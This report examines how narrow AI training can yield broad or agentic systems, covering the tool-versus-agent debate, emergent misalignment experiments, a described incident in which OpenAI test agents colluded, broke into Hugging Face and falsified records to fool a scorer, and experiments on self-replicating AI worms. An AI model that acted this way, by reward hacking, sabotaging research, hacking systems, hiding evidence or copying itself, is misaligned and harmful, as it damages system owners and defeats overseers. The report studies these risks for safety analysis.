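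One of Gwern's two replies is economic. If a human reviewer takes up half the time of a trading decision, faster software can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. A competitor without the reviewer has no such limit. Reviewers may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

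His other reply is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. In what he calls a trivial proof, he argues that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it does better when acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless.

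The economic reply is the stronger one, at least where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. The proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and the two could be equally good. AlphaFold outperforms human scientists without taking any actions. For many narrow scientific tasks there may be little reason to build an agent, since reading a prediction adds little time to a biologist's weeks of laboratory work.

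*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be better at many jobs than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool would recommend this because it was the right answer, not because it wanted power. But the argument works only if the tool's model of the world includes the tool itself. It therefore has little force for narrow planners such as Google Maps, which can't recommend putting themselves in charge of a project.

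In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky announced that he now gave less weight to his distinction between tools and agents. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. He had expected AI researchers to raise the tool argument against people worried about AI risk, but he didn't see any of them do it. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results and might make a good agent much easier to build than a good tool. The transparent calculations he had imagined were also hard to get from neural networks. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he thought it more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

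Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services, is more ambitious than a single tool. He imagines a large collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating, designing or developing new services. Together they could match a superintelligence, and agents would be one kind of product among many. Whether such a network would count as a general system is a separate question. Drexler concedes that these services could make it easier to build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

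The idea of building AI as separate services hasn't held up well as a forecast about products. GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building agents makes business sense because users want them. Developers can still choose separate services if they are willing to give up some speed and convenience. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this design might make mesa-optimisers less likely while remaining competitive.

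### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped found modern neural networks, wants to keep broad knowledge and take away the goals. The Scientist AI that he and his colleagues propose would have two parts. A world model would come up with theories that explain the available observations, and an inference machine would use the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In symbols, the probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, would be

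P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

The sum runs over all theories T, each weighted by P(T | D). A theory gets more weight if it explains the data better or is shorter, and each extra bit of length lowers its starting probability by a constant factor. If two theories are equally probable, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other, the system should report 45%. An ordinary neural network might settle on one of the theories and confidently report 90% or zero.

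Bengio and colleagues argue that this design prevents the system from having goals of its own. Each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer because of its effect on the world. It would also have no lasting memory to carry a goal from one question to the next. Users could ask about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist, so that it couldn't make its own predictions come true. The system could also check the actions of less trustworthy agents and block any whose probability of harm exceeded a limit.

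The theory's weak point is that the unique correct answer exists only for a perfectly trained system. Any real inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the answer, and its errors might follow a pattern nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues expected more computing power to shrink the errors, but acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in specific fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. In 2025, nobody had shown that this research plan would work at scale.

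It also does not by itself stop people from turning the system into an agent. A user could keep asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software carry out each answer, and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and propose using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but they say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. The same method already works on a language model that has had only its initial training. Such a model has no goals, but it will continue a text in which a character has some.

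Their proposal is for a system with broad knowledge but no agency, which is nearly the opposite of a narrow agent. It is useful here mainly as a reminder that a system can be broad without having goals. Karnofsky's argument for tools is strongest for narrow planners that have no information about their own existence, and weakest for general models, which a few lines of software can turn into agents.

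### Narrow training with broad effects

Several experiments seem to show that narrow training can produce bad aims. In the best known, Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with security holes and no warning. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

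When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, training on the same kind of code didn't make the model broadly misaligned, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The journal version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

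Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, among other material. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The 20% figure applies to questions that Betley's team selected, so it isn't a rate for everyday use. A misaligned answer is also weak evidence of a goal, because a model can talk about enslaving humans without taking any steps towards it.

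*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, examined a model's actions as well as its answers. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave the model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew the tricks would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to have better aims than it did. When asked to help with code for research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

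Standard safety training fixed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations but left some misalignment in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour mostly didn't spread to other situations. Because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them, the experiment shows what learned cheating can lead to but doesn't show how often a developer would run into it by accident.

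In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues examined why some questions draw much worse answers than others after a model is trained on a narrow task. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the task equally well and kept the model better behaved elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The pattern of misbehaviour seems to depend on what the model had already learned.

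All of these experiments gave general language models a small amount of training on a narrow task. GPT-4o had already learned from its training data to associate hidden security holes with people who mean harm, so training it to write insecure code also brought out malicious behavior. A model trained only on protein structures has no such association. The experiments are therefore a concern mainly for developers who train a general model for one job and assume that its other behavior will stay the same.

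### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The task was narrow, but the agents ran on general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

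The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and many did so even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

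METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a shortcut to the right answer, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended method. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the record. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the others.

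METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. The team had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions.

METR interprets the agents as trying to pass a test, not to survive or gain power for its own sake. That aim still led them to gather allies, access computers without permission, and hide evidence, which are the kinds of intermediate steps that the argument about instrumental goals predicts. This behavior required only a goal that the agents couldn't reach honestly and enough knowledge to look for another way.

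Nobody has established where the tendency came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants answered, including whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it. If they can, the incident would resemble Anthropic's experiment on a much larger scale.

The test set the agents' narrow goal, but nearly everything else came from the models' general knowledge. The agents got their mistaken idea of the scorer from reading the research paper about ExploitGym. They knew that a scorer existed, that it might read their records, and that other agents were running nearby. A program trained only to exploit software errors could not have read the paper, and would probably have failed the impossible tasks without affecting anyone else. But developers who want a cyber tool today usually start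 from a language model because it can already program, and a tool built that way can also read the paper.

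## Could self-replicating AI be dangerous without general intelligence?

A program needs neither goals nor intelligence to spread. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine without human help for decades. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Another worm, NotPetya, caused over $10 billion of damage later that year. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

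A worm of this kind exploits only flaws that its author chose in advance, so it fails against machines whose owners have patched them. According to Guan and colleagues, patching has so far been enough to interrupt such worms. Luck also helped against WannaCry, which looked up an unregistered web address before it ran. When the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, most of the spread stopped.

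### What a language model adds, and what it costs

A worm that carried a language model could examine an unfamiliar machine for weaknesses and try another attack if the first failed. Fixing one flaw would still leave the worm other ways in. The model could also work out how to run a copy on computers with different chips, software and amounts of free memory.

A worm that carried its own language model would be much larger than a conventional worm and harder to run. WannaCry was a file of a few megabytes that ran on ordinary office computers. A language model's weights take up gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed usually takes a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, take up about 119 gigabytes, and that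 only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. So a language model could get a worm into more machines, but few of those machines could run the model.

A copy on a weak machine can partly get around this problem by sending requests to a model on a stronger one. Alternatively, several weak machines can each hold part of the model. Both arrangements create more network traffic and can fail when one machine goes offline.

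### Early tests of copying

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. According to the Czech report *AI se umí zduplikovat!* from Živě.cz, each model had access to a Linux command line and received the order "replicate yourself". The model had to identify its own files and start a second working copy on the same computer or another one in its network.

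BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Llama replicated itself in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. These percentages are rough because the researchers ran only ten trials. They also gave the models software for planning and running commands, and neither model would have succeeded without it. The models replaced missing files and stopped conflicting programs. In one case, a model shut itself down by restarting its computer to fix a problem.

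The researchers told these models to copy themselves, and nobody asked them to break into anything. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, notes that the result fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The study did show that two models well behind the best of their day could install copies of themselves.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the components of self-replication separately with RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its owner's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components.

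In one of the better results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. But a model can reach even odds over ten tries with a success rate of only 7% per try. At that rate, a replicator that had to get through four steps in a row, each on the first attempt, would succeed about once in 50,000 times. A real agent could retry failed steps, so its chances would be better, but success on individual steps is still weak evidence that it could complete the whole process.

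AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which Air and colleagues cite, reports that success in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, but in an experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), over half of the language models tried to replicate when they were put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. A worm doesn't depend on any such tendency, because a person can tell it to spread.

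### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined breaking into a server and copying a model in one test. Air and colleagues gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a named server and install a complete model there, along with the software that lets the model act. The servers belonged to the researchers, and each had one easily exploited weakness and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

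The open-weight models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B did best, succeeding in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. It ran on a single data-centre GPU that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it refused 77 of 124, so its overall success rate was 7%. These refusals offer little protection because anyone with an open-weight model can train them away.

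The highest figure, 81%, is how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed the weights of another model, Qwen3.5-122B, on one of the same deliberately vulnerable servers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the same in 33% of runs. The 81% doesn't measure self-replication, because Anthropic keeps Opus's weights private and the model had no way to copy them.

| Model and release date | Took full control of the server | Copied Qwen's weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
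|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

All three models got into the server almost every time, so the test was too easy to show any progress in hacking. The progress it did show was in moving and installing a very large model, which mostly requires the skills of a competent system administrator.

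Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies by itself. Starting from a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It found a different weakness each time and had no human help. Each copy did what the original had done, so this was full self-replication, but it was demonstrated only once. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, only 9% of attempts at a second copy and 6% at a third succeeded.

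Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested something closer to a real worm in June. They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, with weaknesses common in company networks. The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for one GPU and had no advance information about which machine had which weakness. In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to 20.4 machines on average, and its longest line of descent reached seven generations. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the language model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine.

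The worm also used public security notices to exploit three flaws that became known only after the model's training had ended. Owners often take months to install a fix, so a worm that uses a notice on the day it appears could attack their machines before they are patched.

The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed. According to the paper, dividing a network into sealed-off sections, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching would all still interrupt the spread.

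### Anthropic's television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic turned its attention from servers to household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. These devices are cheap, and their makers usually secure them poorly.

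A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Television boxes could run a model, but very slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes how 15 boxes, costing about $55 each, jointly ran Google's Gemma4-26B model at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one. At that speed, a paragraph of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes.

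For the replication test, Anthropic used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and removed some of the security steps. Each device accepted commands over a connection that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unaided.

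GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. It takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a television box, so it managed the spread from a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. The models small enough to fit on the boxes couldn't manage the spread themselves.

Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with around 30 billion parameters should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. This projection is rough because it relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, and replication may not improve at the same rate. Claude went from 16% to 81% in Palisade's test within a few months, so small models could catch up suddenly or earlier than projected. However, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have passed a test without passwords.

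Reports of AI attacks also need careful checking. When outages hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November 2026, the homeland security secretary repeated an acquaintance's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators and companies traced the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

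### When a population of copies grows

Whether a replicator spreads or dies out depends on two rates. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the fraction of copies that people remove per day. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

If the replication rate b is 0.5 per day and the removal rate d is 0.1 per day, one copy becomes about 160,000 in 30 days. If d rises to 0.6 while b stays the same, 1,000 copies fall to about 50 in the same time. Defenders therefore need to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy quickly. They can also lower b by patching machines.

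Chance matters a lot at the start. In the simplest version of this model, where births and removals happen at random, a single copy's line dies out with probability d/b, which is 20% in the growing example. With ten independent copies, the probability that all ten lines die out is about one in ten million. The formula stops working later because the replicator runs out of vulnerable machines and defenders change their behaviour.

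The experiments give a rough idea of b. The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 20 others in a week, an average growth rate of a little over 0.4 a day, with nobody removing copies. For television boxes, Anthropic estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device. That would allow at most about 0.5 to 0.9 new copies a day, if every attempt worked and the next device was always within reach. Small models currently fail too often to come close to this rate.

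The removal rate, d, could be low. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and a d of 0.1 corresponds to an average of ten days before removal. Removal could take longer on devices that hardly anyone inspects, such as television boxes. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), took over more than 1.8 million Android devices without needing a language model, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. A slow replicator could spread on such devices even though it would die out in a well-run company network.

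A self-replicating AI could spread from one device to two million in about nine weeks if the number of infected devices doubled every three days, nobody interfered, and vulnerable devices didn't run out. That spread takes 21 doublings, and Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Tom's Hardware presents a different calculation as a reason for calm: infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. That total adds up the time spent by all the copies, which would work simultaneously.

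### Soft targets and conspicuous traffic

All these experiments can be criticized for using targets that were easy to hack. Palisade's servers had no firewall for web traffic and no software to detect intruders, and they exposed login details in a way that real applications rarely do. Palisade also told its agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues accept this criticism and say that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They reply that hacking ability is improving separately, and that they set out to study what happens after a break-in.

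That is a fair reply for a study of copying, but it means that Palisade's percentages are not estimates of success rates on the internet. The complaint applies less to the Toronto experiment, because that worm had to find its own targets and weaknesses, although the researchers had made sure there were weaknesses to find. It applies least to household devices, since Kimwolf's success shows that many of them are easy to attack.

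Tom's Hardware argues that an AI worm's traffic would also make it very easy to detect, because it would send files of many gigabytes and coordinate machines that share one model. Anthropic partly agrees. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that a worm would have to trade speed against stealth, which helps defenders.

Palisade's researchers are less reassured. Their agents transferred the weights in several different ways, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for, and large model files are normal traffic in companies that work with AI. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. Detection was slower than that in the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI noticed its own agents' unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. In a home, the traffic might be easier to spot when a device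 sends the weights out, because a television box streaming a film downloads several gigabytes but doesn't upload that much.

Critics also ask why an attacker would use a self-replicating model, since a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, while a television box would need a day or more to set up one copy of a model. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, likewise finds the threat less novel than it seems. Guan and colleagues answer that attackers used to choose between a worm that spread cheaply but had only a few methods of attack and a team of experts who could tailor an attack but cost a lot. A worm that tailors its own attacks and runs on hijacked computers would offer both advantages, at no extra cost per victim.

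Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid that uses ordinary code for routine steps and queries a language model only when something unexpected happens. This would avoid most of the traffic and delay, and it seems the most likely form for the first damaging AI worm. If the worm queried a commercial model through a stolen account, the provider could cut off its access, but nobody could do so if it queried models on captured machines.

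### From a persistent botnet to a catastrophe

A self-replicating AI could be hard to remove without being powerful. Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, which Tom's Hardware puts at over two million devices at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, with 15 devices running each copy. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and a single large AI company has many thousands of those. Making more copies also doesn't make any one of them more intelligent.

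A replicator that ran in data centres would be more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar scenario involving a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like that might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it through a botnet that defenders couldn't remove. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, IBTimes UK reports. That is many times the cost of NotPetya, but less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. People could die if hospitals or power stations stopped working. Countries could still recover, even if they had to disconnect networks and replace many machines.

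To threaten humanity's survival, the replicator would need most of what Vermeer's team at RAND listed, including control of some physical means of killing people and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. Copying itself would help it stay hidden and endure, but wouldn't help much with the rest. Outlasting society would be especially hard, because its copies depend on electricity, networks and replacement parts that people provide, and would soon shut down without them.

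Persistence could still contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. First, damage could accumulate in the way Kasirzadeh describes, with a botnet that nobody can remove harming power grids, banks and hospitals until a society can't cope with the next war or pandemic. Second, the copies might become more capable. Air and colleagues mention that a replicator could substitute one model for another, and in some of their runs agents fetched weights from a public website without the researchers suggesting it. A population that survived for years on neglected hardware could switch to better open-weight models as developers released them. It would then be made up of capable agents that no one controlled, although the most capable models might still need more hardware than it could capture.

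Every model in these experiments was a general language model, though some were small enough to run on a single GPU or even a home computer. They relied on their general abilities to read error messages, write installation scripts and interpret security notices, none of which AlphaFold could do. A system that could only break into computers might spread as WannaCry did, but it would probably get stuck on machines its developers hadn't prepared it for, and it couldn't use a laboratory or a weapon. A narrow replicator could therefore cause expensive damage and be very hard to get rid of, but it would need much broader abilities to threaten humanity's survival.

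## How likely is a broadly capable system to emerge from narrow development?

The models in the self-replication experiments were general from the start, but a developer who tries to build only narrow systems could still end up with a broad one in four ways. A narrow training objective might require broad ability. Skill in one subject might carry over to others. People might combine many specialist systems into one broad system, or a system that specialises in AI research might build a general successor. The first has already happened, since every large language model began with a narrow objective. The other three are much less certain.

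### One objective, many abilities

In its initial training, a language model has a single task, which is to predict the next token of a text. Its penalty for each token is

loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance loses one bit, and a model that gave it one chance in a thousand loses about ten. To do well on "17 × 24 =", a model has to expect 408. To do well on a half-finished recipe, it helps to know what cooks do after browning the onions. Nobody has to set arithmetic or cookery as a separate task, because every ability that makes some text more predictable lowers the loss a little.

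If this explanation is right, the breadth comes from the text, and the same objective should produce a narrower model when the data is narrower. Evo 2, one of the DNA models behind the artificial phages, is a good test case. It was trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters, about as many as a medium-sized language model. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could work out a new rule from a few examples in the prompt without further training, as language models can. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string, and encoded the bits as random DNA letters for Evo 2 and as random digits for Qwen3, a family of language models. In both families, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of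 examples.

Evo 2 acquired a modest ability that nobody had trained it for. Given a single example, it did far worse than a program that always guesses the most common answer, and nearly all the tests were puzzles about short strings. It can read and write only DNA letters, so it can't write messages to people or plan a crime.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model learns the principles behind its data, either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. But when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, it got them badly wrong. The law of gravity implied by its answers made no physical sense and changed with the set of planets they tried. According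 to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravity failed to emerge inside such a model even with 20 billion tokens of training data. Vafa and Chang's transformer had learned rules of thumb that worked for one task, rather than Newton's laws, which it could have applied to other problems in physics.

### When a narrow skill needs broad training

A developer who wants only one skill may have to train a system on many others to get it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows this with an artificial task. Each input has 68 bits. Four are switches, and each switch has its own hidden group of four bits among the other 64. When only one switch is on, the network must output whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 bits together. For example, if the groups contain 1, 2, 0 and 2 ones, the total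 is 5 and the answer is "odd".

Problems like this are hard for neural networks because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than random guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network doesn't try the combinations one by one, but the numbers give some idea of why the small groups are so much easier to find. Once a network can handle the four groups separately, it only has to combine four results.

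Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples. In this experiment, broad training was therefore the only practical way to get the narrow skill.

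This may partly explain why general models are so good at many specialised jobs, but Michaud and colleagues emphasise that the task is contrived. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on huge amounts of text. AlphaFold didn't need to either. The result shows that breadth can be necessary, but not how often. Hacking and AI research are probably more like the combined task than protein folding is, because both draw on reading, programming and planning.

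A developer could also train a broad model and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues compared three ways of making a small specialist: pruning, which deletes parts of a large network and briefly retrains the rest; distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one; and training a small network from scratch. The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples for a network of a given size, and the other methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to predict Python code. Pruning again needed less data than the alternatives to reach the same quality at the same size, though that comparison assumes somebody has already trained the general model.

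Pruning doesn't necessarily remove the unwanted skills. In the networks trained on the artificial task, different skills often shared neurons. After the researchers pruned a network as far as they could while keeping one skill, a little retraining could often restore part of another. They solved this in the artificial case by first training with a penalty that pushes unneeded neurons towards zero. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the language model's other skills survived pruning. They also found that deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so there was no obvious set of Python-specific parts to keep. A company could sell such a model as a narrow coding tool without knowing what else it can still do.

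### Training on mathematics, logic or poker

Many developers now improve language models by rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics, which are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that, in most of them, the gains hadn't carried over to other subjects.

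To find out why, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, raised its average on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its score also rose from 29.7% to 40.6% in programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% in graduate-level science. Its average on four tests of skills such as conversation and following instructions rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. When the model instead learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, it improved at mathematics, but its average on those last four tests fell to 21.1%.

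Most of the study's most dramatic gain, from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test ACPBench, probably came from the way Huan's team tested the untrained model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on mathematics problems from Huan's dataset, and they measured a rise on ACPBench from 54.3% to 66.1%.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

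| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

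Mathematics training doesn't reliably make a model more general. The same training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but had the opposite effects on Gemma.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple theory, in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes it favour the strategies that worked on the training problems. In an idealised case, its chance of picking a working strategy on a new kind of problem becomes

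P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities are those of the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model uses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and mathematics training favours A and B. If only A works on the new problem, the chance of success doubles, from 20% to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If only C works, it drops from 50% to zero.

There is some evidence that most of what looks like transfer may be a model making better use of abilities it already had. Qwen answered 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training. After training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the untrained model's answers to the same question, but the untrained model may have been capable of some of these strategies too, since 16 answers can easily miss a rare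 one.

Work on other subjects supports this reading. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Its mathematics score rose from 36% to 61%, almost as big a gain as mathematics training produced. But mathematics training raised its score on the logic puzzles only from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 98%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training data contained a lot of mathematics and few puzzles of this kind.

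Games can have a similar effect. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model by having it play a simplified form of poker against itself, and its average on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 43.4%. A Llama model gained only 2 points from training on three games. Starting scores are again a problem, because the untrained Qwen model got 73.4% on the mathematics test in this study, more than it reached in Yang's training logs even after mathematics training.

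*Gym-V* (2026) found that training on one visual game seldom improved performance on others by much and sometimes reduced it. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) gives a stronger hint that narrow training can produce broad ability. A model that learned to use a teacher's comments on mathematics problems also became better at using feedback on programming, and an ability to learn from correction would be useful in nearly any job.

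### Superhuman systems that stayed narrow

Every model in these transfer experiments had already trained on a huge range of text. Systems that started without that training have stayed narrow. AlphaGo and OpenAI Five beat the best human players at their games but could do nothing else. *Stratagem* (2026) attributes this to the training signal, since rewarding a system only for winning teaches it rules of thumb for that game. Aguirre also lists chess, poker and drone racing as superhuman narrow skills. AlphaFold's success with proteins has not made it better at general chemistry or conversation.

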